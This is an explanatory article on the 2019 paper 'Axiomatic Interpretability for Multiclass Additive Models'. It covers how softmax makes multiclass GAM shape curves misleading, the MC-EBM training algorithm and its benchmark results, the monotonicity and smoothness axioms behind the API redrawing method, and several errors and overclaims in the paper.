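# "Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models" (Zhang, Tan, Koch, Lou, Chajewska and Caruana, KDD 2019)

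## Additive models, and why their curves mislead with three or more classes

*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (2019) is a machine-learning paper about generalized additive models, which are statistical models that people favour because plots show how they make a prediction. Xuezhou Zhang (University of Wisconsin–Madison), Sarah Tan (Cornell), Yin Lou (Ant Financial), and Paul Koch, Urszula Chajewska and Rich Caruana (Microsoft) wrote it. They released a draft in October 2018 under the title *Interpretability is Harder in the Multiclass Setting* and presented the paper in August 2019 at KDD, a large conference on data mining. The paper extends one training method for these models, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), from two possible outcomes to any number. It also shows that the plots can mislead with three or more outcomes, and proposes a way to redraw them.

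A generalized additive model (GAM) turns each input feature into a number and adds the numbers up. For a case with features $x_1, \ldots, x_d$ the total is

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_d(x_d),$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each $f_i$ is a *shape function*, the curve that gives the contribution of feature $i$ at each of its values. The total $F$ is the *logit*, the score before the model converts it to a probability. If every shape function is a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression; a GAM lets the lines bend and jump. In its plain form it does not allow features to interact. Age contributes the same amount whatever the patient's blood pressure, so one plot can show everything the model does with age.

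### Reading a curve when there are two outcomes

With two outcomes, say death and survival, the model needs only one logit, and the logistic function turns it into a probability: $P = 1/(1 + e^{-F})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −1 gives 27% and −2 gives 12%.

Zhang and colleagues take their example from medicine. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), trained an additive model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. The model's age curve sits at about −0.27 for patients under 50. It then climbs, crosses zero at around 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86. To get a feel for the scale, take a patient at the baseline logit of −2.197, a 10% risk, and let only age vary. Putting the published scores through the logistic formula gives a risk of 7.8% below age 50 and 13.6% at 86. (This leaves out the model's ten extra terms for pairs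 of features, such as age with cancer.)

Zhang and colleagues imagine how a physician would read the slopes and jumps of such a curve. Risk is low and flat from age 18 to 50, then rises slowly until 67 and quickly until 90, with a small jump at about 67, a few years after people typically retire. Caruana and colleagues had examined the same curve in more detail. They thought the jump at 67 might be real, since retirement can change people's activity, their insurance and how soon they see a doctor. They also noticed a jump at 86, which might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or might be an artefact, because the error bars widen there. They suspected that the drop above 100 came from mild overfitting, because very few of the patients were over 95.

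The same pneumonia model had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. Because the asthma plot shows this pattern, a reader could spot it and remove it before the model led a hospital to send an asthmatic patient home. Jumps in the curves can be useful too. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, attribute them to doctors' habit of deciding on treatment at round-number thresholds. In intensive-care records that one hospital system collected over three decades, sudden rises in mortality risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had smoothed out in the later data, but the one at 80 remained.

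One line of calculus, which the 2018 draft leaves out, shows why the habit is safe with two outcomes. Differentiating the logistic formula gives

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = P(1-P)\, f_i'(x_i).$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ is positive for every patient, so the probability rises and falls with the curve, whatever the patient's other features. An upward jump in the curve is also an upward jump in the probability. Only the size of the effect varies. A given step in the logit changes the probability much more for a patient near 50% than for one near 2%. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), an engineering paper on ground movement in earthquakes, likewise states that a falling curve means a falling probability when the other features are held fixed.

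"Safe" here means faithful to the model, which may itself be a poor guide to the world. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that even a model with a single output does not have unique curves, because one can add a constant to one feature's curve and subtract it from another's. A worse problem is that when features overlap in what they measure, quite different sets of curves can fit almost equally well. In one of their simulations, a model with the three features that drove the outcome had a test error of 0.528, and a model that swapped one of them for a stand-in had 0.539. These problems limit what a GAM can teach anyone about pneumonia, but they do not break the link between a fitted curve and the same model's own probability, as adding a third outcome does.

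### What softmax does to the curves

Suppose the outcome is now one of $K$ mutually exclusive classes, for instance survival and several causes of death. The model computes a logit for each class, so every feature has $K$ shape functions, $f_{ik}$ for feature $i$ and class $k$. The *softmax* formula converts the $K$ logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{F_k}}{e^{F_1} + e^{F_2} + \cdots + e^{F_K}}, \qquad F_k = \sum_i f_{ik}(x_i).$$

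Every class's logit appears in the softmax denominator, so a class's curve can rise while its probability falls if the curves of the other classes rise faster. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in their survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, identify this as a difficulty specific to problems with many classes.

There is a further problem, which is that the curves are not unique. Choose any function $g_i$ of feature $i$ and add it to all $K$ of that feature's curves. Do the same, with other functions, for as many features as you like, and write $G(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i)$ for the sum. Every logit has grown by the same $G(x)$, and

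$$\frac{e^{F_k + G}}{\sum_j e^{F_j + G}} = \frac{e^{G}\, e^{F_k}}{e^{G} \sum_j e^{F_j}} = \frac{e^{F_k}}{\sum_j e^{F_j}} = P_k .$$

Adding the same function $g_i$ to every class's curve for feature $i$ changes no prediction, because the common factor cancels. This holds for any $g_i$, whether it is a ramp, a wave or a staircase. Zhang and colleagues call the set of models that make the same predictions an *equivalence class*. Every model in the class has the same training loss, since the loss depends only on the predicted probabilities. Because $P_j / P_k = e^{F_j - F_k}$, those probabilities determine the differences between a feature's curves (up to a constant) but not the slope of any single curve.

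A toy figure in the draft shows four sets of shape functions for a single feature and three classes, A, B and C. All four models make identical predictions, but their curves look different. In the first set some curves fall and some rise, in the second all three fall, in the third they fall and then rise, and in the fourth they oscillate. Because there is only one feature, Zhang and colleagues can also plot the probabilities themselves, which show A becoming steadily more likely and B and C steadily less. A reader of the second plot would have concluded that A was becoming less likely. A fifth set of curves, produced by the paper's redrawing method, does match the probabilities. This check isn't available with many features, because the probability depends on all of them at once and has no single curve to plot.

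A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the effect using only the softmax formula. Suppose a model has one feature $x$ and three classes with logits $2x$, $x$ and $0$. At $x = 1$ the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the second class has probability 2.718/11.107 = 0.245. The same calculation gives 0.333 at $x = 0$ and 0.117 at $x = 2$, so the probability of the second class falls as its logit rises.

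| $x$ | First class: curve | Probability | Second class: curve | Probability | Third class: curve | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.867 | 2 | 0.117 | 0 | 0.016 |

The second class's curve rises from 0 to 2 while its probability drops by almost two thirds. The third class's curve is flat, which a reader would take to mean that $x$ doesn't affect that class, but its probability falls almost to zero.

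Subtracting $x$ from all three curves gives $x$, $0$ and $-x$, so the second class looks unaffected by the feature. Subtracting $2x$ instead gives $0$, $-x$ and $-2x$, so the second class seems to become less likely as the feature increases. Neither subtraction changes the probabilities in the table.

### Curves against a base class

Statistical software usually settles the ambiguity by convention. It picks one class as the base, fixes that class's curve at zero, and draws the others relative to it, which is the *base-class view*. The R package mgcv works this way. The user supplies one formula for each category except category zero, as Wood explains in the manual page *GAM multinomial logistic regression*. In a model of causes of death, survival would be the natural base.

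An ordinary two-class GAM already shows one class relative to a base class. A softmax over two logits equals the logistic function of their difference, so the single curve on the pneumonia plot is the curve for death minus the curve for survival. With two classes, that difference captures the feature's whole effect on the prediction. Three classes have three pairwise differences, and a plot against one base class shows only two of them directly, so the reader has to work out the third.

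The base-class view correctly shows how each class's odds against the base change. The logit of class $j$ in this view equals $\ln(P_j / P_{\text{base}})$, the logarithm of those odds. In the worked example, with the third class as base, the second class's curve is $x$, and its odds against the third class rise from 1 to 2.72 to 7.39. But its probability falls, because the first class's curve, $2x$, rises faster and draws probability away from both other classes. Making the second or the first class the base subtracts $x$ or $2x$ respectively from every curve, which produces the other two pictures. So whether the second class appears to rise, stay level or fall depends on which class the analyst chose as the base.

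Econometricians already had a version of this warning in their textbooks. Their *multinomial logit* is the softmax model with straight-line shape functions, so that each class has one coefficient per feature instead of a curve. *Multinomial Choices and Event Counts*, a chapter of William Greene's *Econometric Analysis*, notes that adding the same vector to every class's coefficients changes no probability, sets one class's coefficients to zero to remove the slack, and then differentiates. If $a_k$ is the coefficient of a feature $x$ for class $k$, then

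$$\frac{\partial P_k}{\partial x} = P_k \Big( a_k - \sum_j P_j a_j \Big).$$

As a feature increases, the probability of class $k$ rises only if the feature's coefficient for that class exceeds the average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Greene therefore warns that the effect on the probability "need not have the same sign" as the coefficient. The chapter's example, a model of occupation on a seven-level scale fitted to 601 survey responses, contains such reversals. For category 4, the coefficient on sex is +4.06 and clearly significant, but the effect on the probability is −0.126.

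In *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients*, Rodríguez uses data from 1987 on whether young men were in school, at home or working, with school as the base category. The coefficient for being black in the equation for work is +0.311, and he calls it a common mistake to conclude that black men in the sample were more likely to work. Their average predicted probability of working was 72.8%, compared with 77.1% for the others with the same education and experience. The positive coefficient means only that their odds of working rather than being in school were higher. Their coefficient for being at home was much larger, +0.813, and this lowered their probability of working.

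Greene's formula also applies to GAMs, with the slope $f_{ik}'$ in place of the coefficient. In the worked example at $x = 1$, the three slopes are 2, 1 and 0, and their weighted average is 2 × 0.665 + 1 × 0.245 = 1.575. The second class's slope of 1 is below that average, so its probability falls. Under the formula, a naive reading of the curves still works in two cases. If the base class is close to certain, the weighted average is usually close to zero, so a base-class curve gives roughly the right direction. And if a feature enters the logit of only one class, that class's curve has the right sign for everyone. Outside these cases, an analyst may force a curve to rise because medical knowledge demands that risk rise, and the probability may still fall. *ParamBoost* (2026), which presents a newer way of fitting GAMs, cites Zhang and colleagues for this point.

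The weights in that average are the probabilities for the particular case, so the direction of the effect can differ between two people with the same value of the feature. Econometricians therefore average the effect over the sample and report one number per feature and class. The 2018 draft cites none of this work and calls the breakdown surprising, though Greene's readers would already have known about it. But a table of average effects would lose the bends and jumps along the whole range of a feature, which are what people want from a GAM. Keeping them requires choosing which of the infinitely many equivalent sets of curves to draw.

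## Training the multiclass model and testing its accuracy

The first half of the paper by Zhang and colleagues explains how to fit the curves that are later redrawn. Their algorithm is MC-EBM, which the 2018 draft calls MC-iGAM. It builds on work from 2012, in which Lou, Caruana and Johannes Gehrke compared ways of fitting GAMs to regression and two-class problems. The best performer was *boosting*, which builds a model out of many small corrections, each fitted to the errors that remain. Their version used small decision trees, each limited to one feature. MC-EBM applies the same method to $K$ classes.

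### One round of training

The algorithm runs as follows, with the settings that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

1. Set every curve to zero, so that each class starts with a probability of $1/K$.
2. Take the first feature. For each training case and each class, compute the *residual*, which is 1 or 0 (whether or not the case belongs to the class) minus the predicted probability.
3. Draw a random sample of the cases with replacement, and grow a tree with three leaves that splits on this feature alone. Do this 100 times.
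4. Work out a value for each leaf and class, average the values over the 100 trees, multiply by the learning rate of 0.01, and add the result to the class's curve.
5. Go on to the next feature with fresh residuals. After the last feature, start a new round. Stop after 5,000 rounds, or sooner if the loss on held-out data no longer improves.

Training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Under softmax, the derivative of this loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $P_k - 1$ if the case belongs to class $k$ and $P_k$ if it does not. The residual is the negative of this derivative, so adding it to the logit moves the logit in the direction that reduces the loss.

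For the size of the step, write $r_k$ for the residuals of class $k$ and sum over the cases in a leaf. The leaf's value for that class is

$$\gamma_k = \frac{K-1}{K} \cdot \frac{\sum r_k}{\sum |r_k|\,(1-|r_k|)}.$$

In the denominator, $|r_k|(1-|r_k|)$ equals $P_k(1-P_k)$, the curvature of the loss, whether or not the case belongs to the class. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives a Newton step, which is longer where the loss curves less. The step is approximate because it treats each class's logit as if the others were fixed. The factor $(K-1)/K$ makes sense with two classes, where each curve takes half a step in opposite directions, so the difference between them moves by one full Newton step.

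Here is a leaf worked by hand (the numbers are not from the paper). There are three classes, and the leaf holds two cases, each predicted at 1/3 for every class. One of them belongs to class $k$. The residuals for $k$ are 2/3 and −1/3, which sum to 1/3. Each case adds 2/9 to the denominator, for a total of 4/9. So

$$\gamma_k = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{1/3}{4/9} = \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{3}{4} = 0.5,$$

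and at a learning rate of 0.01 the curve rises by 0.005 over that stretch of the feature, leaving aside the averaging over trees. If the other case belongs to a second class, that class's curve also rises by 0.005, and the curve of the third class, which has no case in the leaf, falls by 0.01. The probability of class $k$ goes from 33.33% to 33.50%.

With steps this small, training takes many trees. On a dataset with 85 features, 5,000 full rounds would mean 42.5 million of them. The number of trees doesn't make the finished model harder to read, because a tree with three leaves on one feature is a step function with two jumps, and the sum of a feature's step functions is another step function, which one can store as a table and plot.

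In the worked leaf, the three steps of 0.005, 0.005 and −0.01 sum to zero only because the three probabilities were equal. Suppose instead that a leaf holds a single case, which belongs to the first class and has predicted probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula gives leaf values of 1.33, −0.95 and −0.83, which sum to −0.45. The step therefore lowers the three curves by 0.0015 on average, a common shift that changes no prediction. Such shifts can accumulate over thousands of rounds. This calculation, which is also not in the paper, gives a reason to distrust the raw curves, because part of their shape may come from the path that training took.

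### The test on five datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested MC-EBM on data about infant deaths and on four standard datasets from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. They split each dataset five times into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing (the draft describes 80–20 splits) and averaged the results over the five test sets.

They compared MC-EBM with three other methods. Logistic regression fits only straight lines, so the gap between it and MC-EBM measures how much accuracy the curves add. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, can combine features freely, so the gap there measures how much accuracy is lost by keeping the model additive. The third is mgcv, the R package mentioned earlier, which fits GAMs with *splines*, smooth curves made of joined polynomials. XGBoost had the advantage of settings tuned by random search on each dataset,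 whereas MC-EBM used general defaults.

The table gives balanced accuracy, with cross-entropy loss in brackets. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct predictions within each class, averaged over the classes. Higher accuracy and lower loss are better.

| Dataset | Classes | Cases | Logistic regression | mgcv | MC-EBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths | 12 | 62,944 | 0.213 (0.892) | 0.231 (0.857) | 0.236 (0.829) | 0.246 (0.799) |
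| Diabetes | 3 | 77,975 | 0.387 (0.876) | 0.332 (1.038) | 0.428 (0.840) | 0.447 (0.821) |
| Covertype | 7 | 581,012 | 0.356 (0.719) | 0.507 (0.617) | 0.538 (0.608) | 0.938 (0.087) |
| Sensorless | 11 | 58,509 | 0.832 (0.682) | 0.992 (0.036) | 0.997 (0.017) | 0.999 (0.006) |
| Shuttle | 7 | 58,000 | 0.617 (0.208) | 0.998 (0.001) | 0.972 (0.001) | 0.791 (0.002) |

Zhang and colleagues point out that MC-EBM is closer to XGBoost than to logistic regression on four of the five datasets. They also describe the gap to logistic regression as large, which is fair for the last three rows, where it is 17 to 36 percentage points, but less so for Diabetes (4.1 points) and the infant data (2.3). No method does well on the infant data, though all score far above the 0.083 expected from guessing among 12 classes.

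Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land, is the exception. MC-EBM reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.538 and XGBoost 0.938. MC-EBM's loss of 0.608 corresponds to giving the true class a probability of about 54% (as a geometric average), and XGBoost's loss of 0.087 to about 92%. The likely cause is that MC-EBM has no interactions. Unlike a plain GAM, XGBoost can learn that elevation matters differently on different soils. The mgcv result supports this explanation. mgcv fits its curves with splines, a very different method from MC-EBM's boosted trees, but its loss is nearly the same (0.617), so better curves would probably not have closed the gap.

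### Where the claims and the table disagree

The comparison with mgcv is weaker than it looks. The package's multiclass routine does not scale beyond several thousand cases and five classes, according to its documentation and Zhang and colleagues' own attempts. They therefore trained $K$ separate two-class models, one for each class against the rest, and rescaled the $K$ probabilities to add up to one. MC-EBM trains all its classes together, so a win for it could come from the trees or from the joint training, and the experiment can't separate the two. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless take the result as support for the earlier finding that boosted trees beat splines.

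Something seems to have gone wrong with mgcv on Diabetes. Its balanced accuracy of 0.332 is what guessing among three classes would give. A model with no features, which predicts the overall class frequencies for every patient, would have a loss of about 0.93, calculated from the class balance the paper reports. mgcv's loss is 1.038, worse than this baseline, while logistic regression improves on it with 0.876. Splines don't normally do worse than a constant prediction, so MC-EBM's biggest win over mgcv in balanced accuracy is poor evidence about either method.

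Zhang and colleagues write that MC-EBM outperforms mgcv on all five datasets and both metrics, but their table shows that it does not on Shuttle. There, mgcv has the higher balanced accuracy (0.998 against 0.972), and the two losses are the same to three decimals. The difference in accuracy is small compared with the variation between test sets (a standard deviation of 0.031 for MC-EBM), so it does not establish that mgcv is better on Shuttle.

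The Shuttle row also shows how unstable balanced accuracy can be. XGBoost's loss of 0.002 is close to perfect, yet its balanced accuracy is only 0.791, with a standard deviation of 0.112. Some of the seven classes must be very rare, and a model that gets every case in one class wrong loses a seventh of the possible score, however few cases that class has. MC-EBM's 18-point lead over XGBoost on this dataset therefore comes from a handful of cases.

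The description of the data also contains an error, though it affects no result. The paper measures how evenly the cases are spread over the classes with an entropy score that should equal 1 when all classes are the same size, but the printed formula divides the entropy by $K$. For Diabetes, which has three classes, the score could then not exceed $\ln 3 / 3 = 0.37$, yet the paper lists 0.845. Dividing by $\log K$ instead gives a maximum of 1, and this must be what Zhang and colleagues actually computed.

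### How the software trains these models now

These numbers describe the software of 2018 and 2019. The algorithm lives on in InterpretML, an open-source package that Koch and Caruana helped to create, and its training procedure has changed a good deal. The current defaults, from InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page, compare with the paper's settings like this:

| Setting | Paper | InterpretML, classification |
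|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.015 |
| Leaves per tree | 3 | 2 |
| Trees averaged within each step | 100 | 1 |
| Complete models averaged at the end | 1 | 14 |
| Maximum number of rounds | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Pairwise interactions | none | 3 times the number of features |

InterpretML now trains 14 whole models on different subsets of the data and averages their curves, instead of averaging 100 trees at every training step. This also yields error bars. Users can turn the per-step averaging back on, but according to the documentation, even 20 trees per step will make fitting about 20 times slower.

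In version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, the developers switched the boosting to LogitBoost, according to InterpretML's *Releases*. This method from 2000 uses the curvature of the loss to decide where a tree should split, whereas the paper's algorithm uses it only to calculate the leaf values. The same version ended the strict rotation through the features. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, training now starts with heavily regularised rounds that set the basic shape of each curve. It also mixes in *greedy* steps, which update the most promising feature instead of the next in line, with a default of ten greedy steps for every cyclic one. The developers caution that the new procedure can produce different curves from the old one, so refitting an old model may change its plots. The notes for version 0.7.7 from March 2026, reproduced in NewReleases' *interpretml/interpret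 v0.7.7* (2026), list no further change to the training method.

Interactions are the important addition for the weakness seen on Covertype. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes how the package finds pairs of features that matter jointly and adds a term $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for each, which a reader can inspect as a heat map. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, the developers turned interactions on by default in January 2021 and expected them to raise accuracy substantially in most cases. The current default would allow 36 of the 66 possible pairs of Covertype's 12 features. The documentation gives this default for classification in general, with no separate figure for three or more classes, and the multiclass example in InterpretML's *EBM Internals* uses no interactions. That example shows that the model still has the paper's basic form, with one stored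 score per class for every interval of a feature.

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data that its maintainers keep updating, ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, based on how often one method beats another. In the 2025 ranking, EBMs were above random forests, extra trees (a relative of random forests) and linear models, but below the main boosted-tree libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and the best neural networks.

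By November 2026 the leaderboard had 109 entries, and newer systems such as LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular held the top places, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026). *TabAbax* (2026) gives the tuned version of extra trees an average rank of 57 among the 99 methods on the classification datasets. If EBMs have kept their lead over extra trees, they probably rank near the middle.

That ranking is only weak evidence about the multiclass model. *Position* (2026) reports that 30 of the benchmark's 51 datasets have two classes, 13 have a numerical outcome, and only 8 have three or more classes, so an overall rating mostly reflects problems that don't use MC-EBM's extension to many classes.

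## The two axioms and the method that enforces them

The curves of a multiclass GAM are one of infinitely many sets that give the same predictions, whichever algorithm fits the model, so the analyst has to decide which set to draw. Zhang and colleagues want people to be able to read the chosen curves as the physician reads the pneumonia plot, by their rises, falls and jumps. With $K$ curves per feature, a reader would have to compare them all, and research on perception suggests that people can't do this with more than a few. Each redrawn curve should therefore make sense on its own.

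### What the axioms require

The *axiom of monotonicity* deals with the rises and falls. Take all the cases that share the value $v$ of feature $i$. For each one, work out how fast the logarithm of the predicted probability of class $k$ changes as the feature changes and everything else stays fixed, then average over the cases. This is the *average log-probability slope*. The curve's own slope must not have the opposite sign:

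$$f_{ik}'(v) \times \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \log P_k}{\partial x_i} \;\Big|\; x_i = v\right] \ge 0$$

for every feature, class and value. At a jump, or for a feature with discrete values, the size of the step takes the place of the slope.

The *axiom of smoothness* deals with the jumps. Among all the equivalent models, it selects the one whose curves have the smallest total roughness. The axiom allows any measure of roughness, and Zhang and colleagues choose *quadratic variation*. For a feature with discrete values, this is the sum of the squared steps. For a continuous feature, it is

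$$V(f) = \int f'(x)^2\,dx + \sum (\text{jump})^2,$$

where the integral covers the stretches between jumps. Squaring makes one large jump expensive. A curve that rises by 1 in a single step has a quadratic variation of 1, while a curve that makes the same rise in ten equal steps has 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

A two-class model can satisfy both axioms. Split its single curve $f$ into $\tfrac{1}{2}f$ for death and $-\tfrac{1}{2}f$ for survival. The difference between the two is still $f$, so no prediction changes. The pneumonia model's age curve, which runs from −0.27 to +0.35, becomes a curve from −0.135 to +0.175 for death and its mirror image for survival. Zhang and colleagues give this split as their example, and a little algebra confirms it. If $P$ is the probability of death, the log-probability slopes are $(1-P)f'$ for death and $-Pf'$ for survival, so both curves have the right sign. For smoothness,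 suppose that one adds some function $g$ to both curves. The squared slopes then add up to

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}f' + g'\right)^2 + \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}f' + g'\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}f'^2 + 2g'^2,$$

which is smallest when $g' = 0$. The base-class view, with $f$ for death and zero for survival, also satisfies monotonicity (a flat curve never has the wrong sign), but it has twice the quadratic variation.

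### Why a valid set of curves always exists

With more classes, one needs to know that the equivalent models include at least one that satisfies monotonicity. The proof by Zhang and colleagues relies on a property of softmax that they call *ranking consistency*. Change one feature of one case, and let $\delta_j$ be the resulting change in the logit of class $j$. The probability of class $j$ is then multiplied by

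$$\frac{P_j(\text{new})}{P_j(\text{old})} = \frac{e^{\delta_j}}{\sum_l P_l(\text{old})\, e^{\delta_l}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so ranking the classes by change in logit also ranks them by proportional change in probability. In the earlier example with logits $2x$, $x$ and $0$, moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ changes the logits by 2, 1 and 0 and multiplies the probabilities by 2.00, 0.73 and 0.27.

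The ranking is the same for every case with the same value of the feature, so averaging preserves it. When the classes are ranked by the slopes of their curves, those with positive average log-probability slopes come at the top and those with negative ones at the bottom. Adding a suitable number to all the curves' slopes puts zero between the two groups, so each slope has the same sign as its class's average log-probability slope, which is the paper's feasibility theorem.

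Greene's formula for the slope of a probability gives a shorter proof, which also yields a specific shift. Dividing it by $P_k$ shows that, for a single case, the log-probability slope of class $k$ is $f_{ik}' - \sum_j P_j f_{ij}'$. Averaging over the cases with $x_i = v$ leaves the curves' slopes as they are, since these depend only on $v$, and replaces each $P_j$ with its average $\bar P_j$:

$$a_k = f_{ik}'(v) - m, \qquad m = \sum_j \bar P_j\, f_{ij}'(v).$$

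Each class's average log-probability slope $a_k$ is the slope of its curve minus a term $m$ that is the same for all classes. Subtracting $m$ from every slope is therefore a legitimate shift, and it makes each curve's slope equal to $a_k$, so the two have the same sign. For a jump, the average logarithm of the denominator in the ranking formula takes the place of $m$, and it is also the same for every class.

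### The API algorithm

Many shifts usually satisfy monotonicity, and *Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability* (API) picks the one that gives the smoothest curves. It measures smoothness by quadratic variation, which is a sum of squared slopes, so it can solve a separate problem for each value of each feature. Each problem has one unknown, the shift $g_i'(v)$ added to all $K$ slopes.

1. Compute the $K$ slopes at this value, and the average log-probability slope of each class.
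2. Centre the slopes by subtracting their plain mean. This makes the sum of squares as small as possible.
3. If a class now has the wrong sign, move the shift to the nearest value at which every sign is allowed.
4. After doing this for all values of the feature, integrate the shifts (or add them up, for discrete values) to get the function $g_i$, and add it to all $K$ curves.

The allowed shifts form an interval. A class with a positive average log-probability slope must not end up with a falling curve, so the shift can't be below $-f_{ik}'$ for any of these classes. The one whose curve has the smallest slope (the most negative, if any of them fall) sets the limit. Call it $J^+$. Among the classes with negative average slopes, the class $J^-$ with the largest curve slope sets the upper limit in the same way. Writing $\bar f_i'$ for the mean slope, the solution is

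$$g_i' = \max\left(-f_{iJ^+}',\; \min\left(-\bar f_i',\; -f_{iJ^-}'\right)\right).$$

The printed algorithm omits the derivative signs on the right-hand side, so it uses the heights of the curves instead of their slopes. This must be a slip, because the minimisation problem it solves, stated just before it, is about slopes. Anyone who codes the printed line will get wrong curves. For the logits $2x$, $x$ and $0$, the correct shift in slope is −1 everywhere, but the printed formula gives 0 at $x = 0$ and −2 at $x = 2$.

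API also needs data, because the average class probabilities depend on who is in the sample. Two hospitals that use the same model on different patients could get different plots, even though the model would give any particular patient the same prediction at either hospital.

### When the two axioms conflict

A calculation that is not in the paper, using the formulas above, shows that the axioms can conflict. Suppose that at some value of a feature the curves of classes A, B and C have slopes 3, 1 and 0, and that the average class probabilities are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.96. Then $m$ = 3 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.08, and the average log-probability slopes are 2.92, 0.92 and −0.08. As the feature increases, A and B become more likely and C becomes slightly less likely.

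Centring subtracts the mean slope of 1.33, which leaves slopes of 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. B's curve then falls while its probability rises. Any shift below −1 would make B's curve fall, so API shifts the slopes by −1 instead of −1.33, and they become 2, 0 and −1.

| Drawing | Slope of A | Slope of B | Slope of C | Sum of squares | Satisfies monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 1.67 | −0.33 | −1.33 | 4.67 | No |
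| API | 2 | 0 | −1 | 5.00 | Yes |
| Average log-probability slopes | 2.92 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 9.38 | Yes |
| C as base class | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10.00 | Yes |

As written, the axiom of smoothness requires the smoothest of *all* equivalent models. That is the centred model, which here violates the axiom of monotonicity, so no set of curves satisfies both axioms. API provably delivers the smoothest model among those that satisfy monotonicity, although Zhang and colleagues write that it provably satisfies both axioms. The conflict arises whenever some class's slope lies between the plain mean and $m$. This can't happen with two classes, because the plain mean and $m$ both lie between the two slopes. With three or more, it is most likely when one class is much more common than the others.

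The result also depends on measuring roughness by squared slopes. With absolute slopes, the best shift would subtract the median slope, giving slopes of 2, 0 and −1 without any correction. With three classes, this measure never conflicts with monotonicity, because the class with the middle slope becomes flat.

Zhang and colleagues point out that API also works on multinomial logistic regression, where every curve is a straight line, but API can bend those lines. Suppose the slopes stay at 3, 1 and 0 for every value of the feature, while A gradually replaces C as the most common class. API draws B as flat while $m$ is below 1. Once $m$ passes 1, B's average log-probability starts to fall, centring becomes acceptable, and B's line falls with a slope of −0.33. The kink marks a real turning point in B's average log-probability, but the plot shows a level line to the left of it, where B was becoming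 more likely.

### What a reader can and cannot infer from the redrawn curves

A flat curve is therefore no evidence that a feature has no effect on a class. API turns the logits $2x$, $x$ and $0$ into $x$, $0$ and $-x$. The second class then looks unaffected, although its probability rises until $x = 0$ and falls after that. The axiom permits this because its inequality includes zero. If the inequality were strict, the example with A, B and C would have no smoothest model, because B's slope could always be brought a little closer to zero.

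The steepness of a curve can also mislead. API gives C a slope of −1, but the average slope of C's log-probability is −0.08. A reader who took the −1 as the change in log-probability would expect C's probability to fall to 37% of its value for each unit of the feature. Using C as the base class gives curves for A and B that are much closer to their true slopes than API's are. This holds more generally when one class dominates, because $m$ is then almost equal to that class's slope, so subtracting either gives nearly the same curves.

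There is also a gap between the axiom's wording and its formula. In words, the axiom asks a curve to follow the average predicted *probability*, but the formula uses the average *log*-probability, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the cases at some value of the feature form two groups of equal size, with class probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and that the three curves have slopes 1, 0 and 4. For the first class the formulas give:

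| Group | Weighted mean slope | Log-probability slope | Probability slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 0.8 × −0.2 = −0.16 |
| Starts at 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 0.1 × 0.5 = +0.05 |
| Average | 0.85 | +0.15 | −0.055 |

Logarithms measure proportional change, so the large relative gain in the group that starts at 0.1 outweighs the smaller relative loss in the group that starts at 0.8. In absolute terms the loss is bigger. The monotonicity axiom forbids a falling curve for this class, even though the expected number of cases in the class falls. (API draws the curve flat here.)

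The reader can trust the gaps between curves, since they give the odds of one class against another in every equivalent drawing. A gap that widens by 2 multiplies those odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, for every case. The class whose curve has the highest slope at a given point gains probability, or at least loses none, for every case there, because a weighted average of slopes can't exceed the largest of them. By the same argument, the class with the lowest slope never gains. For the classes in between, the reader has to rely on averages.

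### Other ways to show a feature's effect

One could plot the predicted probabilities to show directly whether a class becomes more or less likely as a feature changes. If the model has several features, the analyst has to average over the others, for example by setting everyone's age to 70, recording the mean prediction for each class, and repeating this for other ages. These averages can include implausible cases, such as a 90-year-old with the medical history of a teenager.

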